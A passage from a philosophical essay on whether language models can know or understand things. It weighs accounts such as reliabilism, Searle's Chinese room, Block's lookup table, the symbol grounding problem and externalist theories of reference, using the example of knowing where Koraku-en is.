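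Critics can accept all this and concede little. Budding accepts that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge, according to *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an interview in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site. Speakers tacitly know rules of grammar that they have never heard of and might not accept if a linguist explained them. This knowledge helps them understand sentences, but they don't believe the rules in the way they believe that it is raining. A critic can therefore say that a model with tacit knowledge has what underlies a speaker's beliefs but doesn't have the beliefs themselves.

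### Systematic understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also gives weight to the difference between a rule and a list. Freeborn proposes four conditions for "systematic understanding" of a property of some target. The system must contain an adequate model of some part of the target, and the model must track the property without memorising it. Stable links, or "bridge principles", must connect the model to the target. In Othello-GPT, one such link is the convention that each token stands for a particular square. Finally, the system must be able to use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

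The condition about memorising has a mathematical version. Let D be a set of data, H a hypothesis about it, and L the length in bits of the most efficient description. The hypothesis compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

Stating the hypothesis and then filling in what it leaves out takes fewer bits than listing all the data. A lookup table saves no bits. A network can compress accidental features of its training data, so the pattern also has to hold in new data from the same source, and the system's predictions should stay roughly the same when irrelevant details change.

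One of Freeborn's examples is a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network got the sums in its training set right but failed on new ones. After much more training, it learned a representation that depended on the total of the two numbers, and then got the new sums right. Freeborn thinks few networks do this well in every area. According to the "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", deep learning systems often have systematic understanding, but it consists of many locally reliable patterns instead of a few general principles.

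The proposal is a good account of what the clock-arithmetic network gained, which is an understanding of one small subject. It explains little about what it takes to know where Koraku-en is. The garden is in Okayama because a local lord built it there, and a system has to memorise that location because it can't work it out from a general pattern. A chatbot could memorise the location of every garden in Japan without understanding anything about them in Freeborn's sense.

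Freeborn presents the account as deliberately thin and does not claim to analyse the ordinary concept of understanding. Freeborn leaves large language models for later, since one would first have to ask whether they understand human language and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world. The account also uses "agent" very broadly, to include an organisation, or a network together with the software that encodes its inputs and decodes its outputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* makes the similarly limited claim that structures in language models are functionally analogous to the understanding that consists in seeing connections. A critic who thinks that only a subject with beliefs can understand anything can accept both papers' findings and add that condition.

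### From answers to beliefs

Critics usually start with belief and argue that a model without beliefs can't have knowledge. Timothy Williamson, who defends knowledge-first epistemology, thinks knowledge can't be analysed into belief plus further conditions. He takes knowing to be a basic mental state that someone can have only towards truths, and believing something to be roughly treating it as if one knew it. On this view, we can ask whether the chatbot knows where the garden is without first establishing that it has a belief. But the chatbot would still need a mind to know this, because knowing is a mental state.

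Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also argue from knowledge to belief, but try not to rely on a theory of either. They start with what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. If something keeps giving correct answers to different questions about a subject, they infer that it knows about the subject, and if it knows things, they infer that it believes them. They also hold that answering is an action, and that actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

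Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They point out that teachers set tests because correct answers are evidence of knowledge. If Adam accepts this evidence from students but not from Claude, he needs to give a reason. He also has to explain why Claude keeps getting capitals right, because without knowledge its success looks like a fluke.

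Adam has a good reply to the charge about flukes. Claude's success would not be a fluke if its internal states carried information about Spain and shaped its answers, and someone who denies that models know anything can accept that they have such states. Cappelen and Dever might respond that knowledge requires nothing more, but to argue this they would have to give an account of what knowledge is, which they meant to avoid.

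They stress that their argument is about evidence. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have strong evidence that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Similarly, a thought experiment about something that answers questions without a mind would not show that ChatGPT has no mind. The argument would also still hold if Radford were right that Albert, the quiz contestant, knows when Queen Elizabeth died without believing it, because knowledge would still be good evidence of belief. The critic has to identify a feature that minds need and show that models lack it.

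The critic bears that burden only if the initial observation is sound. Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them. They would put our success rate well over 99%, since hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has beliefs, and they argue that people soon realised that ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned responses, had no mind. But refrigerators are easy cases, because nobody trained them on human conversation. Our success with silent objects is weak evidence of how well we judge objects that developers have built to talk as we do. This is the generality problem again, applied to our own judgement. Cappelen and Dever reply that we aren't just recognising human beings, because we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. That is true, but the writers who invented those creatures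 decided that they had minds, so readers didn't have to work it out for themselves.

The word "answer" is also ambiguous. An atlas's index can answer where Okayama is, but nobody infers that the atlas knows. Cappelen and Dever's link from answers to knowledge is therefore doubtful if answering means only producing the right words. The link is plausible if answering means understanding a question and telling someone something, but a critic will deny that we have observed a chatbot doing that. Cappelen and Dever are right that anyone who grants that a model answers questions in this fuller sense will find it hard to deny that it has beliefs and knowledge. But a critic can accept that Shanahan's imaginary BOT says that Burundi is south of Rwanda without granting that it answers in this sense.

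### Knowledge without a knower

Karl Popper offered a way to say that a model contains knowledge without calling it a knower. In a 1967 lecture, *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, he distinguished knowledge as a state of mind from objective knowledge, which consists of theories, problems and arguments. He imagined a disaster that destroys all our machines and everything we have learned about using them, but spares our libraries and our ability to learn from books. Civilisation could recover after much suffering, but if the libraries were destroyed too, recovery would take thousands of years. Popper concluded that the contents of books have an importance of their own, regardless of who is thinking about them. He thought that even a book of logarithms calculated and printed by a computer, and never read by anyone, contained objective knowledge as long as someone could in principle understand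 it.

A language model could easily contain objective knowledge in this sense. People can't read its weights, but they can ask it questions and check the replies, and they could learn the location of Koraku-en this way. This fits Goddu and colleagues' comparison of models to maps. *Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models* argues that language models are capable of a form of knowledge that may not be justified true belief, and it raises the question of whether knowledge can exist independently of a conscious observer. Popper would say it can. But his notion of objective knowledge is weaker than it may sound, because it includes theories that turned out to be false.

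The verdicts in the table assume that the chatbot reliably gives the right city and that an internal state representing the garden's location helps produce the answer.

| Account | Does the chatbot know that Koraku-en is in Okayama? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional analysis | Only if it has a justified belief | Whether there is a belief, and what justifies it |
| Reliabilism | Yes, if it believes its answer | Whether there is a belief from a mostly accurate process |
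| Instrumental knowledge | Yes, if the state counts as an instrumental belief | Reliable performance across many tasks |
| Tacit knowledge | Perhaps, in a limited sense | Whether one internal cause lies behind the related answers |
| Systematic understanding | No verdict on isolated facts | Whether the system has a compact model that yields predictions |
| Knowledge-first | Undecided | Whether the chatbot can have mental states |
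| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Whether it really answers questions, and whether anything outweighs that evidence |
| Popper's objective knowledge | No, but it may contain the knowledge | Whether someone could understand the content |

### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers on these questions in *Defining Knowledge*. They recruited volunteers through mailing lists and university contacts, and 105 people responded. About 50% called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists.

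| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they know things in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. People who say that models don't know anything now may just think that models make too many mistakes. The question about theory comes closer to the structural claim, and a third of the philosophers answered no. Fewer people denied that non-human entities in general can know things (22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists). The respondents were small groups of volunteers who answered when models were much weaker, so the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion.

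Fierro and colleagues also asked respondents to rate five definitions of knowledge on a scale from 1 to 5. Both groups liked the definition on which knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists rating it 4 or 5. For justified true belief, the figures were 47% and 57%. The two groups differed most over knowledge as simply true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. A definition based on useful predictions was rejected by 60% of philosophers, while computer scientists were split. That definition is the closest of the five to instrumental knowledge, although Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" misled some respondents.

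The least popular definition treated knowledge as something that cannot be analysed, and 84% of philosophers rejected it. Fierro and colleagues attribute this view to Williamson, but their version for language models counts a proposition as known if it is in the model's "knowledge bank", even if it is false. Williamson considers truth essential to knowledge, so their definition can't be used to judge what his theory implies about machines.

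A model can know something under one definition of knowledge but not another. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, about platypuses. It replied that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Under the true-belief definition, which the researchers take to require consistency, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers imply that they are not. It does know this under the justified-belief definition, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. It also knows this under the predictive definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

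The consistency requirement is much too strict. It demands that a believer accept everything that follows logically from a belief, which nobody does. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs. Passing the tests also wouldn't settle the dispute about knowers. Fierro and colleagues stipulate that a model believes a proposition if it assigns that proposition high confidence compared with the alternatives, but the critics deny that such confidence amounts to belief.

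### Does a new definition change the subject?

Yildirim and Paul suggest that we may be in a conceptual revolution in what we take knowledge to involve. Critics can reply that this gives an old name to a different concept. P. F. Strawson raised this objection to Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which replaces vague everyday concepts with exact ones. Strawson would say that if someone asks what knowledge is and we define something else, we have not answered the question.

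Redefining a term does not always evade the question. Carnap's example was "fish", which people once applied to whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it let them make more true generalizations about the animals it covered, and nobody now thinks they avoided the question of whether whales are fish. A broader concept of knowledge could be justified similarly if it served the old concept's purposes at least as well.

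Edward Craig argued in 1990 that the concept of knowledge serves to pick out good informants. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, defend a similar view of understanding. They think we use the concept to find people we can trust and learn from, because it is hard to observe directly whether someone will cope with unfamiliar problems. A trainee pilot may land well on a calm day, but we also want to know what she will do when an engine fails. So we look for signs that she has a good mental model of the aircraft, such as clear explanations and sensible answers to "what if" questions.

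Reliable performance largely meets this need, which counts in favour of instrumental knowledge. A traveller who wants to visit Koraku-en may not care whether the chatbot has beliefs as long as it sends her to the right city. But Queloz and Beckmann say that the usual signs of understanding are reliable because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to produce them consistently without the underlying mental model. A language model has learned from very many human explanations, so a good explanation from it may be weaker evidence of such a mental model. Queloz and Beckmann also think that many deep learning systems have "opaque understanding", with great predictive power but a model too complicated for anyone to inspect or pass on.

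The revision therefore answers the objection that models know nothing in any useful sense. It does not refute the structural claim, which is about ordinary knowledge, and Yildirim and Paul accept that instrumental knowledge counts as ordinary knowledge only if it includes some worldly content. Their dispute with the critics is more than verbal because calling someone a knower creates expectations. If a friend knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama, we expect her to notice when a guidebook puts it in Kyoto, and to stand by her answer if someone challenges it without giving a reason. Instrumental knowledge guarantees neither unless they are among the tasks at which the system reliably succeeds.

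## Can a system give right answers without understanding them?

A person who says that Koraku-en is in Okayama normally understands the sentence. Critics doubt that a chatbot understands its answers, however often they are right, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how it could know that they are true. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block gave this doubt its classic form in the early 1980s. Each imagined a machine that answers as well as a person and concluded that the machine lacks something the person has. Searle's argument covers every possible program, while Block's covers only some.

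### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people say no, even though the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could do the same because it contained general information about restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that such a program literally understands the story, and that it explains how people understand stories. Searle called this position "strong AI" and set out to refute it.

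Searle imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing others back. He doesn't know that the batches contain background information, a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those.

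The argument runs as follows:

1. A computer program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form, whatever they mean.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow the rules of any program, including one that answers perfectly in Chinese.
3. He would not come to understand Chinese by doing so.
4. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.

It follows that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding. Searle also argues for this more directly. A belief is the belief that it is raining because of its content, which people can express in many different languages, but a program has only form. In linguistic terms, it has syntax but no semantics. Searle thinks a computer's understanding of anything is zero, not merely partial like his own understanding of German.

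Searle's argument also applies to language models, even though they don't contain hand-written rules about restaurants. Each step a model takes is arithmetic, which Searle could in principle do with pencil and paper.

When Searle tried the example out on researchers, some at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. He thinks it is absurd to suggest that a subsystem in him could understand Chinese without his noticing. The part of him that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part has only rules about which squiggle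 follows which. If suitable inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, he would have to say that his stomach understands things too, since we can also describe digestion as information processing.

Memorising the system proves less than Searle thinks. He infers that if he memorised it and still didn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him would understand it either. Suppose he memorised the weights of Othello-GPT and worked out its moves in his head, taking the tokens for meaningless marks. He wouldn't know he was playing a game, but the numbers he calculated would still track the discs on the board, and changing those numbers would change the moves. A process in his head can therefore have a property he knows nothing about. Tracking a board is far less than understanding Chinese, so the example doesn't show that any such system understands. It shows only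 that Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether something inside him understands it.

Our intuitions about a task of this size are also hard to trust. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so at one multiplication a second, Searle would spend more than 3,000 years on a single token. His argument doesn't depend on speed, but it relies on our confidence that nothing in this process would understand Chinese, and nobody has experience of such a process.

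Searle's better answer is that the systems reply begs the question. Its defenders' only evidence that the system understood Chinese was that it gave good answers, and the dispute was about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see and limbs to act. Searle notes that this concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols, because it adds causal relations with the world. He also thinks it wouldn't help. If he sat inside the robot handling the symbols, some would come from the camera and some would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this. Again, the operator's ignorance doesn't show that the robot understands nothing. But Searle's point about causal relations is sound. If the word "hamburger" gets its meaning from some connection with hamburgers, no program can supply that connection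 by itself, and he could be right about programs even if some robots understand.

The brain-simulator reply is harder for Searle to answer. Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she understands a story. If we deny that the machine running it understands the story, it seems we must also deny that she does. Searle responds by imagining a man operating a set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. When the man has opened and closed the right valves, the Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but leaves out whatever it is about neurons that produces understanding, just as a computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything.

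Searle argues that simulating understanding doesn't produce it, just as simulating lactation doesn't produce milk. Defenders of strong AI can point out that simulating some things does produce them. For example, a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. Searle rejects even this example. He says that a computer can print "4" in answer to "2 plus 2" but has no idea that "4" means 4. The disagreement is then about whether understanding is more like milk or addition. Searle's example of water pipes that simulate a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't settle this, because individual neurons don't understand Chinese either.

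Searle's conclusion is also narrower than many people assume. He denies that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. He accepts that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too. Whether other materials could have those powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But ChatGPT is a program running on physical chips, which exchange signals with the outside world. To show that it understands nothing, Searle must also show that this machinery lacks the relevant powers of a brain. He believes that ordinary computers lack them, but the Chinese room doesn't show this, and he never identifies the powers.

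### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. The view came from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

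Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour with sensible replies from one side. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge types another, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any Turing test that lasted an hour.

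Block compares his machine with Jones, who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second on one board and first on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. The games are excellent, but they are no evidence of how well Jones plays. Likewise, if the machine makes a clever pun, it is because a programmer thought of that pun for exactly that conversation.

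Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were offering a definition of intelligence, and a single possible counterexample can refute a definition.

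In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues that the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Block had already discussed one possible difference from human behaviour, that the machine stops working when its recorded conversations run out. He pointed out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test lasting 500 years.

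Current language models are not lookup tables. A few hundred billion weights could store only a negligible fraction of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages word for word, but have limited capacity to do so and also produce text that isn't in their training data. Stored games also couldn't explain Othello-GPT's correct predictions for impossible boards. Block says his argument doesn't apply to every machine that people design. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it.

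A weaker sceptical view, described by Millière and Buckner, is that models mostly interpolate, meaning they succeed on problems similar to those in their training data and fail on others. Such a system would do more than copy, but much of the credit for its answers would still belong to the people who wrote the data. Whether this describes a given model is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between chess and chemistry.

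Block concludes that it matters how a machine produces its answers, though he doesn't require it to work like a human brain. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. He rules out one kind of process, and admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" of processing intelligence requires. Evidence about the inside of a network is therefore highly relevant to his argument, and finding a world model there would count in the network's favour. It would make no difference to Searle, who would regard the world model as more syntax.

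### A dictionary and an octopus

If symbols mean nothing to a computer, how do they come to mean anything to us? The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He wanted to know how a system's symbols could have a meaning that didn't depend on an outside interpreter. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains the problem with his example of someone who tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every word she looks up is defined by more Chinese words, so she never learns what any of them stand for. A Chinese speaker can find meaning in the dictionary, but only because he already knows what some of the words refer to.

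He was more optimistic than Searle. He suggested connecting symbols to representations that come from the senses, and thought neural networks might provide these. But a language model is a neural network that has learned only from text, so it seems in the same position as the person with the dictionary.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that a system can give right answers without understanding them. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is so good at finding statistical patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself, and it handles small talk well. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus replies that it's a great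 idea, and A doesn't notice anything wrong. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. By meaning, they meant the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate. The octopus's failure with the bear is no longer good evidence for this, because language models are trained on far more text than two islanders could send, including a great deal about bears, and a chatbot can give the islander sensible advice. Defenders of the argument should say that even an octopus that gave excellent advice wouldn't mean anything by it. That version doesn't depend on the octopus making mistakes, but its defenders need to explain what the octopus is missing.

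People can talk about quarks and ancient Babylon without having seen either, so a lack of first-hand experience can't alone explain why a model would lack understanding. Harnad argues that we can learn words from descriptions only if we have already connected some other words directly with experience. Otherwise, the descriptions just define words using other words we don't understand. This is a plausible account of how people learn. It shows that a model can't learn words the way people do, but it leaves open whether the model's states could come to be about the world in some other way.

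### Do words need intentions behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kinds of intentions. They conclude that language models' outputs have no meaning because the models lack these intentions.

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in the window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though another interpretation was more natural. Pronouns work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing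 the glasses, and they could belong to either of them. If nobody intended any of these readings, nothing makes one of them correct.

The argument also covers words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of sounds could have meant anything, and its meaning depends on the conventions of some community. The speaker's intentions connect her words to one set of conventions rather than another. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English.

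The intentions can be implicit, so they don't demand much thought from ordinary speakers. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models don't have even these intentions. A model breaks text into tokens that often don't match meaningful units, and they say that it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same design can process proteins or the brain activity of a fish, and it has no way to distinguish between them. When Sita gives directions from Jackson Heights to New York University, she uses what she remembers about the places. They say that a model has no such memories, only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

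The point about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the first layer, before attention adds information from the surrounding text. The comparison with proteins is also weak, because it shows only that a network's design doesn't determine what its states are about. Training might still do so. Neurons, after all, use similar signals for sights and sounds.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that even a state that picks out the animal sense of "bat" is only about how people use the word. This objection is stronger, but it undermines their claim that intentions are a separate requirement. On their account, Sita implicitly intends to talk about an animal if her thought about the animal explains what she says. A model with an internal state about bats that explained its output would seem to meet much the same standard. To show that models lack these intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye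 first have to show that no state inside a model is about bats.

### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed externalist theories, which hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Someone gives a baby a name, other people pick it up, and a chain of uses connects later speakers to that person. Suppose Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. It was Kurt Gödel who proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, so she must be referring to him, although her only belief about him is wrong.

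Mandelkern and Linzen, from whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt this example, argue that a language model could refer to Peano in the same way. It has learned from words that people used to refer to things, not from meaningless shapes. If it belongs to our linguistic community, its words can refer to the same things as ours.

But Kripke required an intention here too. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" has to intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she heard it from. If she uses the name for her pet aardvark instead, she has broken the chain. Millière and Buckner describe several ways around this requirement. Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough.

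Names that many people share raise another problem. In an earlier book, Cappelen and Dever proposed that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if most of the training text about people called Muhammad concerned a famous boxer, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. That would be absurd, but not every externalist has to accept it. When a customer gives his name, his message starts a new chain of use, and a theory can include that chain as well as the training data.

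Lederman and Mahowald compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, even though the photocopier intended nothing, because the copy inherits its meaning from her text. But models also seem to introduce new names, such as names for parts of a picture they have just drawn with typed characters, and they can't have inherited those. Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that a model may have intentions, if attributing intentions to it gives the most tractable explanation of its behaviour.

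Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy keeps its meaning only if the copying process preserves it, and that models respond to statistics rather than meaning. If a community spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings, and everything else stayed the same, a model trained on English* would probably end up with the same weights as one trained on English. An externalist can accept this, since she thinks two speakers with identical minds can refer to different things if their surroundings differ. It is also hard to keep everything else the same. If "rain" meant sunshine in English*, people would have to write about taking umbrellas out in the sunshine for the texts to stay the same. What people write depends on what happens to them, so changing all the meanings without changing the texts would require changing the world as well.

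Externalism gives a good reason to think that the word "Burundi" in a chatbot's output refers to Burundi, but much less reason to think the chatbot understands the word. The word "Burundi" in a photocopied atlas also refers to Burundi, and the atlas doesn't understand it.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Another reply starts from concepts that don't refer to a clear object, such as justice or a perpetual motion machine. Piantadosi and Hill argue that such concepts get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, and that text contains plenty of evidence about these relations. This is a version of conceptual role semantics, which Block himself defended in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). It seems to suit language models, because a model that has learned how "justice" relates to "law", "fairness" and "punishment" may have learned most of what the word means.

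The theory is most plausible for logical words. Someone who means "and" by a word is disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". A model could have the same disposition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit called an AND gate follows the same pattern. Its 1s and 0s could stand for true and false, or just for high and low voltage. The pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if A and B already express propositions, so the theory can't start with logical words and then extend to other words.

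Coelho Mollo and Millière think that relations among words can fix the meaning of logical terms, but that for ordinary things, such as dogs, these relations only connect words to other words. Millière and Buckner add that Block's version of conceptual role included links to perception and action, which a text-only model doesn't have in any straightforward sense. Another problem is that if every relation contributes to meaning, learning one new fact about dogs would change the meaning of many other words.

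Relations among words may still carry information about the world, because people who have dealt with dogs and bears wrote the texts. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the ways people refer to things leave patterns in how words relate to each other, and training may turn these patterns into stable numerical relations inside a model. The dictionary example leaves this out, because its reader has only definitions. A language model is trained on billions of reports, instructions and arguments that would have been different if the world had been different.

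### Training, images and action

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish referential grounding, which connects a representation with something in the world, from four other kinds of grounding that critics and engineers often confuse with it. Those four connect a word only with other representations (a sensory image, other words, a database or another speaker's interpretation), which need grounding too. Harnad's proposal has the same problem, since it doesn't explain how sensory representations come to be about the world.

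Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to represent a thing. The state must carry information about the thing, and some process of selection must have favoured the state because it carries that information. In a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they explain how a language model could meet both. Text links the model to the world indirectly, through the people who wrote it, but we also depend on long chains of books and instruments for what we say about quarks. Training for factual accuracy then favours states because they carry information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, especially in a restricted domain such as a board game.

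Wojciech Kryszak, a commenter on the post, asks why the account wouldn't also apply to a simple industrial controller. Engineers tune such controllers, like chatbots, until their internal states guide behaviour successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some controllers have states with content, because they don't think content requires a mind. Other critics question whether models meet the conditions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

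On this account, images alone don't provide grounding. A model that learns from photographs and captions may only have learned which patterns of pixels go with which words. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't help either if the model only translates "pick up the cup" into commands for a separate control system. Searle would agree that a camera and an arm add nothing by themselves, although for a different reason.

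Training a system to act can make it easier to say what its internal states are supposed to be about. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, the robot's own bodily states and records of its movements. This training favours states that help the system act successfully. If a state misrepresents the distance to a cup, the gripper misses, and no human rater has to mark an answer wrong. A chatbot's raters, by contrast, may share its mistakes. But the advantage is limited to what the robot deals with, so learning to pick up cups doesn't ground a word like "Burundi".

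### Could a system without meaning still know something?

If the critics are right that something about a language model lacks meaning, whether the model can still know anything depends on whether only its words lack meaning or its internal states do too.

A lack of meaningful words wouldn't rule out knowledge. A dog can know where its bowl is without words for it, and Searle himself finds it natural to credit dogs with mental states. If a model had internal states about bats, it might know something about them even if the word "bat" in its output meant nothing.

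People could still learn things from the model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that nothing determines what "bat" means in this answer, but the user takes it to mean the animal and may learn something true. They compare this with reading a sentence that an ant has accidentally traced in the sand. But an ant's sentences would be true only by luck. A chatbot is usually right about bats, which is hard to explain if nothing inside it carries information about them.

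It would be a much more serious problem if a model's internal states had no content. Someone who knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda is in a state that is correct because of where Burundi is. A state that isn't about anything can't be correct or incorrect, so it can't be a belief. It can't be knowledge on Williamson's view either, because he thinks that we can know only truths. At most, the model would contain objective knowledge in Popper's sense, as a book can. So a successful argument that nothing inside a computer has content of its own would show that language models know nothing. The Chinese room doesn't establish that computers lack such content, because it leaves open whether something other than the program, such as the machine's history or its connections with the world, could supply it.

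But content isn't enough for knowledge either. Coelho Mollo and Millière think grounded states may be an important step towards knowledge but are probably not sufficient for it. They don't claim that models understand language, know what they mean or have any idea of truth and falsity. A critic can therefore accept that a state inside a chatbot is about Burundi, and even correct about it, but still deny that the chatbot takes anything to be true.

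## Is a model an agent that could know, or a tool that people know things with?

A critic might say that a chatbot takes nothing to be true because it never relies on anything. People rely on it, as they rely on a map. Goddu and colleagues hold roughly this view. They compare models to maps and abacuses, which don't navigate or calculate and have no "destinations to reach or debts to pay". Travellers and debtors have those, and they navigate and calculate with the tool's help. Likewise, when a chatbot seems to write the first draft of a letter, it is performing its user's task, not its own. On this view, the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use the model.

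The argument is that only an agent can know anything and a language model is not an agent, so it knows nothing. Calling the model a tool adds less to this argument than it seems to, because something can serve other people's purposes and still know things. A farmer buys a sheepdog to bring in the sheep, and breeders shaped its ancestors for that job, but the dog still knows where the sheep are. A captain may use a harbour pilot for much the same purpose as a chart, and the pilot knows the channel. Goddu and colleagues would reply that the dog and the pilot also have purposes of their own. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a model has none, which the comparison with a map illustrates but doesn't prove.

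Yildirim and Paul admitted that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models recover the causal structure of the world. The letter replies that it takes three absurd leaps: believing that a model can become the thing it models, that predicting tokens can yield knowledge of causes, and that a model is an agent.

### Can a model become what it models?

Goddu and colleagues call ChatGPT "a pretend subject engineered by real subjects", and say that even the best model does not turn into what people use it to model. This is true of many models, such as a globe, which is not a planet. But a model can still share some properties with the thing it models, as a model aeroplane does when it flies. We would need a separate argument to show that knowledge is a property a model can't share.

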